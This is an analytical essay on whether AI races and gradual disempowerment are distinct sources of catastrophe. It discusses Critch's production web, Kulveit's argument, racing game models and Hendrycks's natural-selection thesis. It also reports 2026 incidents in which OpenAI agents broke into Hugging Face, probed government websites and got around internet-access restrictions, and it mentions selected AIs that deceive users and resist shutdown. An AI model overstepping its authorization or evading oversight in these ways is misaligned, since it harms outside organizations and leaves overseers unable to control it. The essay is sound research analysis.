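Hendrycks and colleagues recommend keeping people involved in important decisions, and think companies and governments will need to coordinate to do this under competitive pressure. Coordination makes sense where a human check takes time that rivals don't spend. It would do less to preserve checks that companies drop because mistakes have become rare. To keep those checks, a government would have to make mistakes more expensive for the company or require the checks by law.

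### From lost jobs to lost control

Mass unemployment alone would not be a catastrophe, especially if governments taxed the owners of AI and paid everyone else an income. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the unemployed might be well provided for, but worry that people would become completely dependent on AI anyway. Job losses would lead to that outcome only if people also lost their skills, their ability to switch off AI systems, and their power to bargain with the systems' owners.

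The loss of skills is the easiest of these to connect to what is already happening. A company that has automated too much can hire people back only if somebody still knows how to do the work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may replace knowledge that people learn from textbooks while making knowledge that comes from experience more valuable. But people start gaining that experience in junior jobs, and a company can save money by training no juniors and hiring experienced people from its rivals. This works until too many companies do it and the experienced people retire. Competition would be causing the problem, because an employer with no rivals to hire from would have reason to train its own workers.

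This would take decades, and the shortage would push up salaries long before the last expert retired. Employers would then have a reason to start training again, unless AI could replace the experts too by then. If remote work is the main reason juniors are struggling, a simpler solution may be to redesign hybrid work around training and mentoring, as the University of Warwick's *remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* suggests.

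People could also become unable to switch the systems off. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to become part of essential infrastructure such as power grids, where turning it off would cause failures that few people would accept. An electricity company could avoid this by keeping enough trained staff to run the grid by hand. In most years it wouldn't need them, and a competitor without them could charge less. A regulator could remove this disadvantage by requiring every company to keep such staff, so losing the ability to switch AI off depends on a failure of government as well as on competition.

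Losing bargaining power would leave people with less control, even if they were well provided for. Workers can strike for higher wages because their employer needs them. If AI does all the work, a strike costs the employer nothing, and people depend on the owners of AI to keep sharing what it produces. Voters could still force the owners to share, unless elected governments had also come to depend on AI or its owners.

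These losses would reinforce one another. The longer an AI runs a power grid, the fewer people will know how to run it themselves, which makes switching the AI off riskier and gives them more reason to leave it on. The process doesn't require a misaligned AI or a badly run company, so it could pass the removal test. Competition would speed it up and make it harder for any one company to resist, but convenience and reliable AI could lead to the same dependence more slowly. As long as people still controlled their governments, public policy could interrupt the process by paying for training, requiring backup staff or taxing the owners of AI.

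## Losing human influence while every AI does as it is told

Governments can limit dependence on AI only while they still answer to the public. Several writers argue that competition could also weaken the public's control over government. People could then permanently lose control of their society even if nobody misuses AI and every system follows its owner's intent. This gradual loss of influence requires only that people keep cutting costs, whereas preventive war, the other main candidate for a catastrophe without misuse, misalignment or organizational failure, requires a leader to order an attack.

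### The production web

Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote the TASRA taxonomy, told a well-known version of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Technology companies sell software that helps managers make profitable decisions. The software can do nearly all of the managers' work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin trading with one another because they close deals faster than anyone else. Machines replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Critch calls the resulting network, which can run without anything from companies outside it, a production web.

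For a while people live well. Goods are so cheap and plentiful that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. Regulators can't follow what the companies do, and even board members can't tell whether their companies serve people or only appease them. Eventually the companies no longer need to appease anyone. They use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive.

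Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one version, companies automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind.

Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one participant, and agent-agnostic because it matters little who carries out which step. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and they arrive no matter who walks in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, because a company whose board refuses to automate will lose its customers to a rival that automates.

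Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept and comments online as tkgilbert, says that market structure explains such outcomes better than individual firms' choices do. He would ask whether there are monopolies, unions and effective regulators. Critch concludes that fixing or shutting down one AI system or company at a time may not be enough, and he wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well.

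### Why institutions have served people

Critch's story is mainly about companies. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to states and cultures. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in all three.

People influence the economy, government and culture deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also have influence because these systems can't run without them. Employers need workers, so they pay wages, and workers spend the money on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably loyal. Cultures need living people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it tends to die out.

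AI that does the same work better and more cheaply would remove these needs. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to listen to citizens who contributed nothing to those profits. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call this the "intelligence curse". As *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains, they named it after the resource curse, the hypothesis that states rich in natural resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties. Once AIs produce most culture, beliefs that harm people could also keep spreading, because their spread would no longer depend on healthy believers.

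People can usually use one social system to correct another. Voters can make governments regulate companies, and protest movements can bring down governments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose influence over the economy, government and culture together. Companies that owned most of the AI could spend more on lobbying and offer governments more revenue. Governments could use AI to shape public opinion, which would make it harder for people to organize against companies or governments.

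Writers describe the result differently. In a model by Chin, people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also considers a world in which people remain numerous and prosperous but have no meaningful say in where civilization is going.

### The argument in five steps

Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

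1. Competitors gain by replacing people with AI, in making decisions as well as in doing work.
2. Institutions respond less to people they do not need.
3. No company or state can stop the process by holding back alone.
4. People cannot coordinate in time to stop it together.
5. Once people have lost their influence, it is hard to get back.

If all five premises are true, people could permanently lose control of society even if every AI does what its owner intends. The argument needs every premise, so moderate doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all five are true at about one in three.

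### Replacing workers and replacing owners

Competitors can gain by replacing workers with AI, and they may replace managers next. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and his co-authors write that companies could come to see AI decision-makers as inevitable because keeping human managers "courts immediate economic disadvantage". They list this under loss of control rather than strategic competition, although competition drives it.

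Owners are harder to replace. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that when people stop earning wages, the income goes to whoever owns the capital, and the owners are people. An owner can compete by letting AI make as much money as possible unsupervised, and still decide how to spend it. If AIs somehow earned wages, competition among easily copied AIs might push those wages down to what it costs to run them. Governments could also tax those wages. Davidson expects wealth to become extremely concentrated but stay in human hands.

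In a reply to Davidson, a member of Kulveit's team questioned how secure this ownership would be. Investors would struggle to keep a steady share of an economy changing so radically, since the companies in today's index funds may not be the ones that matter later. Property rights are also less stable than people in rich countries tend to assume. A shareholder's power depends on courts that will enforce it and directors who understand what the company is doing.

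These are good reasons to think that owners could lose control, but they don't show that a company gains by removing its owners the way it gains by eliminating its payroll. The first premise is therefore well supported for employees but much less so for shareholders.

### Governments that no longer need their citizens

Voters could keep their legal power even if nobody needed their work. Politicians already court pensioners, most of whom do no paid work, because pensioners vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy.

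David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, answered in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that liberal democracy is an "aberration", which arose because states competing with one another needed educated, free citizens. If he is right, elections have always been backed by citizens' ability to strike, withhold taxes or refuse to fight if they are cheated of a vote. A government that didn't need their labor, taxes or military service would risk less by ignoring the result.

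The examples of pensioners and Norway don't fully answer the worry that governments will stop serving people they no longer need. Pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. Norway was democratic long before it found oil, and it still needs its people for almost everything except the oil money. But Norway suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, so a government might go on serving people long after it stopped needing them.

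Davidson accepts much of this premise. He thinks the loss of bargaining power could concentrate power among capital owners, executives and officials, even if none of them set out to seize it. But he doubts that these people would then lose power too.

### The price of staying in charge

The third premise depends on how much a company or state loses by keeping people in control. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who debated the production web with Critch online, thinks the loss is very small. Suppose investors save 99 percent of their income on average, but one saves 95 percent in order to spend a little more on human wants. Christiano estimates that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, this investor's share of it will have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the share falls by just under a third.

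A defender of Kulveit's paper offered a thought experiment in which two teams of people and AIs compete. One team asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other asks for the same but requires that its people stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to survive, but with its people no longer in power.

A critic replied that the second team's AI could pursue power in the same way and still defer to people about how to use the resources in the long run. Making the AI trustworthy might delay the team at the start, but the delay would not recur.

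Losing resources once is very different from losing them repeatedly. Suppose two teams start out equal, and the one that keeps people in charge loses some of its resources relative to the other.

| Cost of keeping people in charge | Careful team's share after 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent, once | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| 1 percent every year | 47% | 43% | 27% |
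| 10 percent every year | 26% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |

Owners who keep people in charge of their AI could plausibly lose 10 percent a year if people have to approve decisions that a rival's AI makes in seconds. The loss could plausibly happen only once if owners can trust their AI to act for them and rarely need to step in. Owners lose more by staying in charge when the AI is less trustworthy, so this premise is much stronger when alignment is poor.

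### Warnings from the AIs themselves

Christiano's main objection to the production web is that AIs serving their companies' owners would help those owners coordinate to avoid it. The outcome is terrible for the owners of every company in the story, so he argues that an AI chief executive that cared about them would warn the board and help negotiate a way out. If food or oxygen were running short, the AIs would put as much effort into securing those as into building factories.

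Carl Shulman, another participant in the debate, argued that coordination would also be easier here than in most coordination problems. A handful of powerful governments could force everyone to slow down, and they already regulate companies and invade small countries for much less serious reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers didn't lie to them, the leaders would know that they were going to die with everyone else. Davidson adds that the leading states and companies answer to perhaps a few dozen people, who would face the same choice repeatedly and so have a chance to keep one another careful, as in the repeated game between two developers.

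Critch replied with a more detailed story. At first the board and its AI chief executive meet regularly, and the board corrects decisions it doesn't like. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without meeting first. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to go ahead anyway, while wishing that all the other boards would stop doing the same. The owners get the warning that Christiano expects, but it doesn't help them.

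Critch also thinks that small imperfections accumulate. If an AI has a 99.99 percent chance of making each decision as its owner would want, it has practically no chance of getting a million in a row right. That is true, but most companies can survive a few wrong decisions, so the danger depends on whether the errors are in the same direction.

Duvenaud concedes that an AI aligned with one person might help that person escape a race to the bottom. He still expects such races to be hard to avoid, because competition happens at so many levels. A treaty between two governments, for example, would leave the companies in each country competing with one another.

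The AIs might also refuse to help. A member of Kulveit's team imagines someone asking a wise AI about this. The AI agrees that society is on a dangerous path and that the government needs massive reform. But it politely declines to advise on how to achieve it, because destabilizing the government is illegal and government-approved overseers are watching the AI.

A warning is most useful to people who can't see the danger, but the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma saw it and raced anyway. Christiano's argument therefore needs AIs that are honest and also make agreements easier to reach and check. Shulman's point about powerful governments is persuasive if the process visibly leads to everyone's death, but less so if leaders stay comfortable and lose a little influence each year.

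Critch and Shulman still disagreed sharply at the end. Critch saw at least a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century, and at most about a 3 percent chance of a takeover by a single AI. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment between AIs and their individual users would remove most of the risk. Neither based his view on a model, so the figures mainly show how differently two well-informed people can judge the same story.

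### Getting control back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Losing influence for a few years would be bad but would not meet this definition, nor would depending on AI or temporarily delegating to it.

Davidson thinks a slow process gives people time to study it and respond, perhaps with AI's help. In the most extreme version, everybody is losing power, so they all have an enormous incentive to stop it. He contrasts this with an AI takeover or a coup, where a powerful opponent would resist any attempt to fix the problem.

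But people may not notice the loss soon enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military systems could shrink in steps too subtle to detect until people had already ceded their authority. People would also be losing the skills, the ability to strike and the off switches they would need to regain influence. The time that a gradual process gives them is therefore useful mostly near the beginning.

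Some people doubt that anyone should want to reverse the process. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, 2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The Industrial Revolution reduced the aristocracy's influence, and few people today regret that. Davidson argues that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, and compares human control to letting a ten-year-old make important choices.

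Davidson's comparison supports delegation, which is different from disempowerment. Someone who hires a lawyer hands over decisions but can still dismiss the lawyer. People who could take back control but chose not to would not have lost it in the sense that matters here. Barnett's example is closer to disempowerment, since the aristocracy did not get its power back. But other people gained from the aristocracy's decline, and there may be nobody left to gain if human influence as a whole declines.

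### Aligned with what?

The most common objection to these stories is that the AIs in them are misaligned, because a system that helps to ruin the people it works for must have something wrong with its goals. Critch's original production web story is open to this objection. He writes that the automated companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", shaped by training that rewarded productive business. Christiano read this as a description of misaligned companies. Critch preferred "imperfectly aligned" but accepted "misaligned". The original story is therefore not a clean example of AI that does what its owners want.

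The version with the board is better. Whether the AI in it is aligned depends on whether alignment means obeying an instruction, serving an owner or serving humanity.

| The AI is aligned with | What it does when the board tells it to stop checking in | Could people lose control of society? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | Obeys, and stops checking in | Yes, including the owners |
| Its owner | Warns the board, looks for a deal with rivals and makes sure the board can change its mind | Most people could; owners only if they fail to agree among themselves |
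| Humanity | Also protects people who own nothing, and won't help to push them aside | Hardly, almost by definition |

An AI that obeys a deliberate order from its board isn't pursuing unintended goals, so it isn't misaligned in the usual sense, even if the board later regrets the order. Gradual disempowerment passes the removal test when AIs are obedient in this way.

If AIs serve their owners' deeper interests, the result is less clear. The farming companies that emptied the aquifer had obedient AI, but it didn't help them because they had no agreement to limit pumping. In some industries thousands of people would have to agree, but only a few dozen people run the leading states and AI companies. Davidson therefore thinks a world where everyone loses power even though alignment is solved is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned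 AI.

If "aligned" means aligned with humanity, critics are right that gradual disempowerment requires misalignment, but this is true almost by definition, since no AI that contributed to such an outcome could count as aligned. In the reply to Davidson, the member of Kulveit's team agreed with the critics under this very strong meaning but disagreed under the ordinary one, in which an aligned AI does what its developer wants.

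The word "owner" is ambiguous, because most AIs work for organizations rather than individuals. Kulveit's team thinks organizations are less aligned with people than they look. An AI could be extremely good at helping a ministry survive without serving the minister, the staff or the public.

A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. Corrigibility would help a great deal with the fifth premise, because people would keep the technical means to change course. It would help less with the third, because a board could still choose never to correct its AI for fear of falling a week behind a rival.

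The argument is strongest for the claim that most people could lose their influence. It requires only that AI is obedient, that institutions respond to people because they need them, and that rulers or owners don't share power out of kindness. For everyone to lose control, either AI would have to be less well aligned or the small group in control would have to fail to protect itself. Whether each outcome counts as a catastrophe depends on what "human control over society" means. If control by any group of people is enough, a permanent oligarchy of fifty people would not be a catastrophe. I think that definition is too loose, because the other eight billion people would have lost as much as if an AI were in charge.

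### Measurements and models

Researchers have only begun to test any of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, looking for ones that risked distorting users' view of reality, leading them to value judgements that weren't really their own, or getting them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but they were considerably more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

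Sharma and colleagues also found that conversations with this potential became more common over time and that users rated them more highly. The ratings matter more for gradual disempowerment than the low overall rate, because they suggest people may like conversations that weaken them. But the study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether people as a group are losing influence over companies or governments. Two of its four authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper, so the study is not an independent check by sceptics.

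*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tests whether an AI assistant that serves its user can leave other people with less influence. In its gridworlds, which are simple simulated spaces made of squares, an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The assistant can reduce the bystander's influence over what happens without any malicious intent. The size of the reduction depends on the assistant's behaviour as well as the layout of the space, so a better-designed assistant could do less damage. The result shows that the problem is possible in principle, but gridworlds are far simpler than an economy.

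Formal models are at an even earlier stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number between 0, for no meaningful influence, and 1, for strong influence, but offers this only as shorthand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it, even within military AI. Kulveit and colleagues list three unsolved research problems: distinguishing helpful AI from AI that displaces human influence, finding the tipping points, and measuring which interventions work. Until somebody solves the first, it may be impossible to tell from the data whether a company has just let AI handle its invoices or has lost control of its finances.

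*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios all assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. This is far from certain. People who were losing their incomes and political influence might strike, riot, or elect a government that banned the technology. Such a backlash could stop the process early, but it could also be a disaster itself.

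### Would it happen without competition?

Convenience alone could lead people to give up some of their influence. The people in Sharma's study who sought a chatbot's approval of their relationship decisions did not need it to keep up with a rival. The assistant in the gridworlds serves only one user and can push a bystander aside without facing a competitor. Even in a world with a single state, officials would give up influence if they let AI draft every law because it does the job well.

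A monopolist in advanced AI could do more damage than convenience could. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that a fully aligned AGI pursues its controllers' goals even when those goals are thoughtless or malicious, and argues that plausibly no human can be trusted with so much power. A single company or government that owned all the advanced AI would no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers, so the second premise, that institutions neglect people they don't need, would fully apply to it. Critch accepts that a single AI power could cover the Earth in factories, though he thinks competition makes this more likely.

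Most people could lose their influence without a race, so gradual disempowerment does poorly on the single-developer test in their case. A race would mainly make the loss happen sooner and leave them less time to build protections.

Competition can take away the choice to keep consulting people. A monopolist who wanted to do so could, but a competitor with the same intentions might not survive. If Duvenaud is right about history, competition between states used to reward governments that educated and freed their citizens. AI could reverse this, so that competition rewards governments that stop spending money on their citizens.

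Competition matters most for the people at the top. A sole ruler with obedient AI might grow lazy and dependent, but could always order the AI to slow down and explain itself. Rulers with rivals might give up that option one decision at a time because their rivals were about to do the same.

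## The argument that a race only makes other risks worse

Someone could accept that AI races are very dangerous and still take them off a list of risk sources. The argument has three premises.

1. A race kills no one directly.
2. Every catastrophe that a race leads to runs through misuse, an accident, a rogue AI or a war.
3. A list of risk sources should name what does the harm.

On this view a race is a risk factor, which is how *The AI Risk Spectrum* classifies it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason similarly, although they strongly oppose racing. They name five catastrophic risks from AI: takeover by misaligned AGI, misuse, preventive war, a gradual transfer of power to AI, and an accumulation of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse. They argue that racing makes many such risks worse, because whoever races has to trade some safety for speed, but they don't include it among the five.

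### Do the premises hold?

A race kills no one directly, but neither does bad management. The gas that killed people at Bhopal escaped because maintenance had been neglected.

The claim that every race catastrophe happens through misuse, an accident, a rogue AI or a war is true of most of the dangers in the 2023 overview. It isn't true of the emptied aquifer or gradual disempowerment, which could happen with obedient AI and well-run companies. Another exception may be the accumulation of disruptions that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, in which rapid advances in AI weaken one part of society after another until a breakdown spreads and society can't recover. Each disruption could come from AI that works as intended, and a race would leave less time to recover between them. Nobody has shown that any of these outcomes is likely, but the claim is about every race catastrophe, including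 unlikely ones.

Preventive war does run through war, but anyone who took the race off the overview's list would have to add a heading for war.

The weakest premise is that a list of risks should name only what directly causes the harm. Organizational failure also causes harm through accidents, so it would have to be excluded too. Taken literally, the premise would even exclude misuse, since a terrorist only releases the pathogen that kills people. The resulting list of pathogens, explosions and missiles might help a hospital prepare but wouldn't help a government much with prevention.

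A defender could say instead that a source must be able to cause a catastrophe without the other sources. Organizational failure meets this standard. Even with no rival, terrorist or misaligned system, a laboratory could use obedient AI to study a pathogen and let the pathogen escape through a broken filter. A race meets the standard only in the exceptional cases above. This is a much better argument, but it is the removal test again, which a landlord who hires an arsonist also fails. To tell whether a race is more like the landlord or the dry grass, we need to know how it makes the other risks worse.

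### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

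A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Beating a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

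*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The table uses the model's formulas with *μ* set to 1. At that value, the least capable team ties with the most capable one if it takes no precautions and the most capable team takes all of them.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
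| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% chance of disaster | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams makes a disaster more likely, and here having more teams does too. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also raises the risk. When every team knows every other team's capabilities, the leader chooses its safety level based on its lead over the second team. With enmity (*e*) at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, so its AI has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

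Extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more than haste and each team knows only its own capability. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Only teams with low capability cut corners in this case, and such a team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody can measure enmity on a scale from 0 to 1. The case of a team with no rivals matters more for the risk-factor argument. Such a team would choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions in the model is lost speed. Competition therefore accounts for the entire risk of disaster, so calling it an "amplifier" greatly understates its role. Yet every disaster in the model is a failure of the winner's AI, so a way to make AI safe at any speed would prevent them all.

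Real developers would probably face some danger even without rivals, because precautions also cost money and nobody knows how to make powerful AI completely safe. The larger the share of the danger that would remain without a race, the more accurate it is to call a race a risk factor.

### When a bigger catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that if everyone would share the catastrophe, competitors won't slow down no matter how large it could be.

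Two rivals are each able to deploy AGI, and it will be safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, whoever deploys first gets a prize *V* and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer a ruin that costs each of them *D*. Deploying costs *I*. The expected payoffs are

going first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

going second: −(1 − *π*)*D*.

The ruin term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. For example, if *π* is 0.8, the prize *V* is 100 and the cost of deploying *I* is 10, then *πV* is 80 and going first is better.

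| Cost of ruin to each player | Payoff from going first | Payoff from going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 70 |

In both rows a player goes first despite expecting a loss. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". With a ruin of 500, it covers prizes from 12.5 to 137.5, and with a ruin of 5,000, it extends to about 1,260. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

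Fear of catastrophe can even make the players race faster. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, a catastrophe counted as a loss of 500 adds 50 to the advantage of going first. Tan suggests that the heads of several leading AI companies reason this way when they say they must stay ahead of less careful rivals.

The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player waits. Tan defends this assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. Abraham and colleagues instead study the choice of whether to race at all, and in their model a large enough shared risk can make mutual restraint stable.

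The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the rival might hold back too, in which case both players get 0. With a ruin of 500, waiting is better than going first if the chance of this exceeds 70 percent, but with a ruin of 5,000, the chance only has to exceed 7 percent. A bigger catastrophe therefore strongly deters going first once each side thinks the other might wait. Tan's result is better evidence for the claim that mistrust makes misaligned AI more dangerous than for the claim that competitors will ignore any danger they share.

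### Extinction or defeat

The 2023 overview makes a similar point about war. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine military leaders who think that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of superhuman AI, but that refusing would mean a 99 percent chance of losing a war. These leaders might accept a risk of extinction that they would never accept in peacetime.

Suppose the leaders count defeat as 1 unit of harm and extinction as *X* units, and that going ahead removes the risk of defeat. The expected harm is then 0.1*X* if they go ahead and 0.99 if they refuse. Refusing is better only if they consider extinction more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

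The answer depends heavily on whose lives the leaders count. The leaders of a country with 4 percent of the world's people might expect defeat to kill all their citizens. If they value every human life equally, extinction is 25 times as bad as defeat and they should refuse, but if they care only about their own citizens, the two are equally bad and they will go ahead.

It also depends on whether autonomy would save them. If survivors still faced an even chance of defeat after going ahead, the threshold would fall from 9.9 to 5.4. That is quite likely if the enemy also goes ahead. The two programmes together would then carry a 19 percent risk of extinction (assuming the risks are independent), although each government had accepted only 10 percent.

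The first nuclear test is a partial precedent. Before the test, a leading scientist on the Manhattan Project calculated that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Oppenheimer thought the calculation was probably wrong, but the team kept debating it until the day of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues present this as an example of poor safety culture. The project began as a race against Germany, but Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so people can also accept such risks after the rival they feared most is gone.

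The leaders in the overview's example know the risk and accept it deliberately, so they aren't careless. Better management might reduce the 10 percent risk but wouldn't change their reason for accepting it. Still, any deaths would happen because an AI escaped control. The race would be a cause of the catastrophe because it led them to take the risk, but it couldn't do the harm alone.

### Natural selection among AIs

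In the models discussed so far, competitors knowingly accept a danger that comes with the technology. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that competition could also create the danger, by favouring AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

The argument starts with the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin, who held that natural selection occurs wherever individuals differ from one another, they pass on their characteristics, and some kinds spread faster than others. Things that aren't alive can also meet these conditions.

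Hendrycks thinks AIs will meet all three conditions. Many developers will build many different systems, partly because relying on a single AI would be inefficient and create a single point of failure. *Introduction to ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2024) explains that AIs pass on their characteristics when developers copy a model, adapt it or train a new one on the same data. AIs can also imitate one another. And companies will make more copies of the AIs that perform best.

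Selfish AIs could spread because they have more options. An AI that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that only avoids getting caught. If breaking the law is profitable and hard to detect, companies that use the second kind will do better, and others will copy them even if nobody wanted a dishonest AI.

Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objects that Hendrycks offers verbal arguments where a formal model, of the kind common in evolutionary biology and economics, would be more useful. Even a very simple model shows that the direction of selection can depend on how well people check AIs. Suppose 1 percent of AIs break the law when they can get away with it, and in each generation companies copy them 20 percent more than the others. Without enforcement, they become the majority after 26 generations. If regulators find and withdraw more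 than a sixth of them in each generation, their share shrinks.

*The Selfish Machine*, a critique in *Philosophical Studies*, distinguishes Hendrycks's argument from the older argument that AIs will try to preserve themselves unless people build them not to. Hendrycks's argument depends on which AIs people and companies copy, and Lewontin's three conditions alone don't determine this. Cattle breeding, for example, meets all three conditions, and it has made cattle more docile.

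Hendrycks and colleagues reply that people have only "nominal influence" over the selection of AIs, because companies have to choose what is competitive over what is safe. They point out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later allowed limited profits to raise money and keep up with rivals. People who left OpenAI over safety founded Anthropic, which then became a commercial competitor.

These examples show that competition can change what a company wants, but not that customers will prefer AIs that deceive them. A company also has good commercial reasons to avoid AIs that lie to its managers. The argument is more convincing for traits that hurt outsiders or are hard to detect. It is also more convincing if AIs come to select one another, since nobody would then be in the farmer's position.

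Selection doesn't strictly require a race either. A monopolist that tested a thousand versions of its AI and copied the highest-scoring ones could accidentally favour versions that cheat on the tests. Having rivals would make it harder for the company to reject a high-scoring version that looked suspicious.

If Hendrycks is right, saying that a race "only makes other risks worse" understates its effect, because competition produces the misaligned AIs. The race still fails the removal test, because an AI that deceives its users and resists shutdown is misaligned, and without misalignment this kind of catastrophe wouldn't happen.

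### Pausing with rivals close behind

In 2026 two leading developers provided evidence about how much rivals affect their decisions. In February Anthropic rewrote its policy for handling dangerous models. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* now relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

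This is unusually direct evidence of racing, because a company said in advance that its caution would depend on how far ahead it was. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly when every team's capability is known.

OpenAI's behaviour later that year suggests otherwise. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. The Associated Press linked the broader pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, while the Press Trust of India linked it to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access on 20 September.

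On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authorization. Google still announced its own new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, two days later. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

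After its policy change, Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). The new policy was therefore a poor guide to what the company would do when it faced a specific problem.

These pauses count against the claim that competition leaves developers no choice. They also weaken Tan's prediction that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would do little to slow the race unless it changed the players' payoffs, though the Hugging Face attack may have changed those payoffs. A company whose agents break into other organizations can expect lawsuits, investigations and lost customers. Its rivals don't share these costs, so the costs don't cancel out in Tan's model.

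The pauses were also a fairly small sacrifice compared with giving up AGI. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks before it shelved the successor, so it still had a new product to sell. A developer willing to delay one model by a few months might still be unwilling to let a rival reach AGI first.

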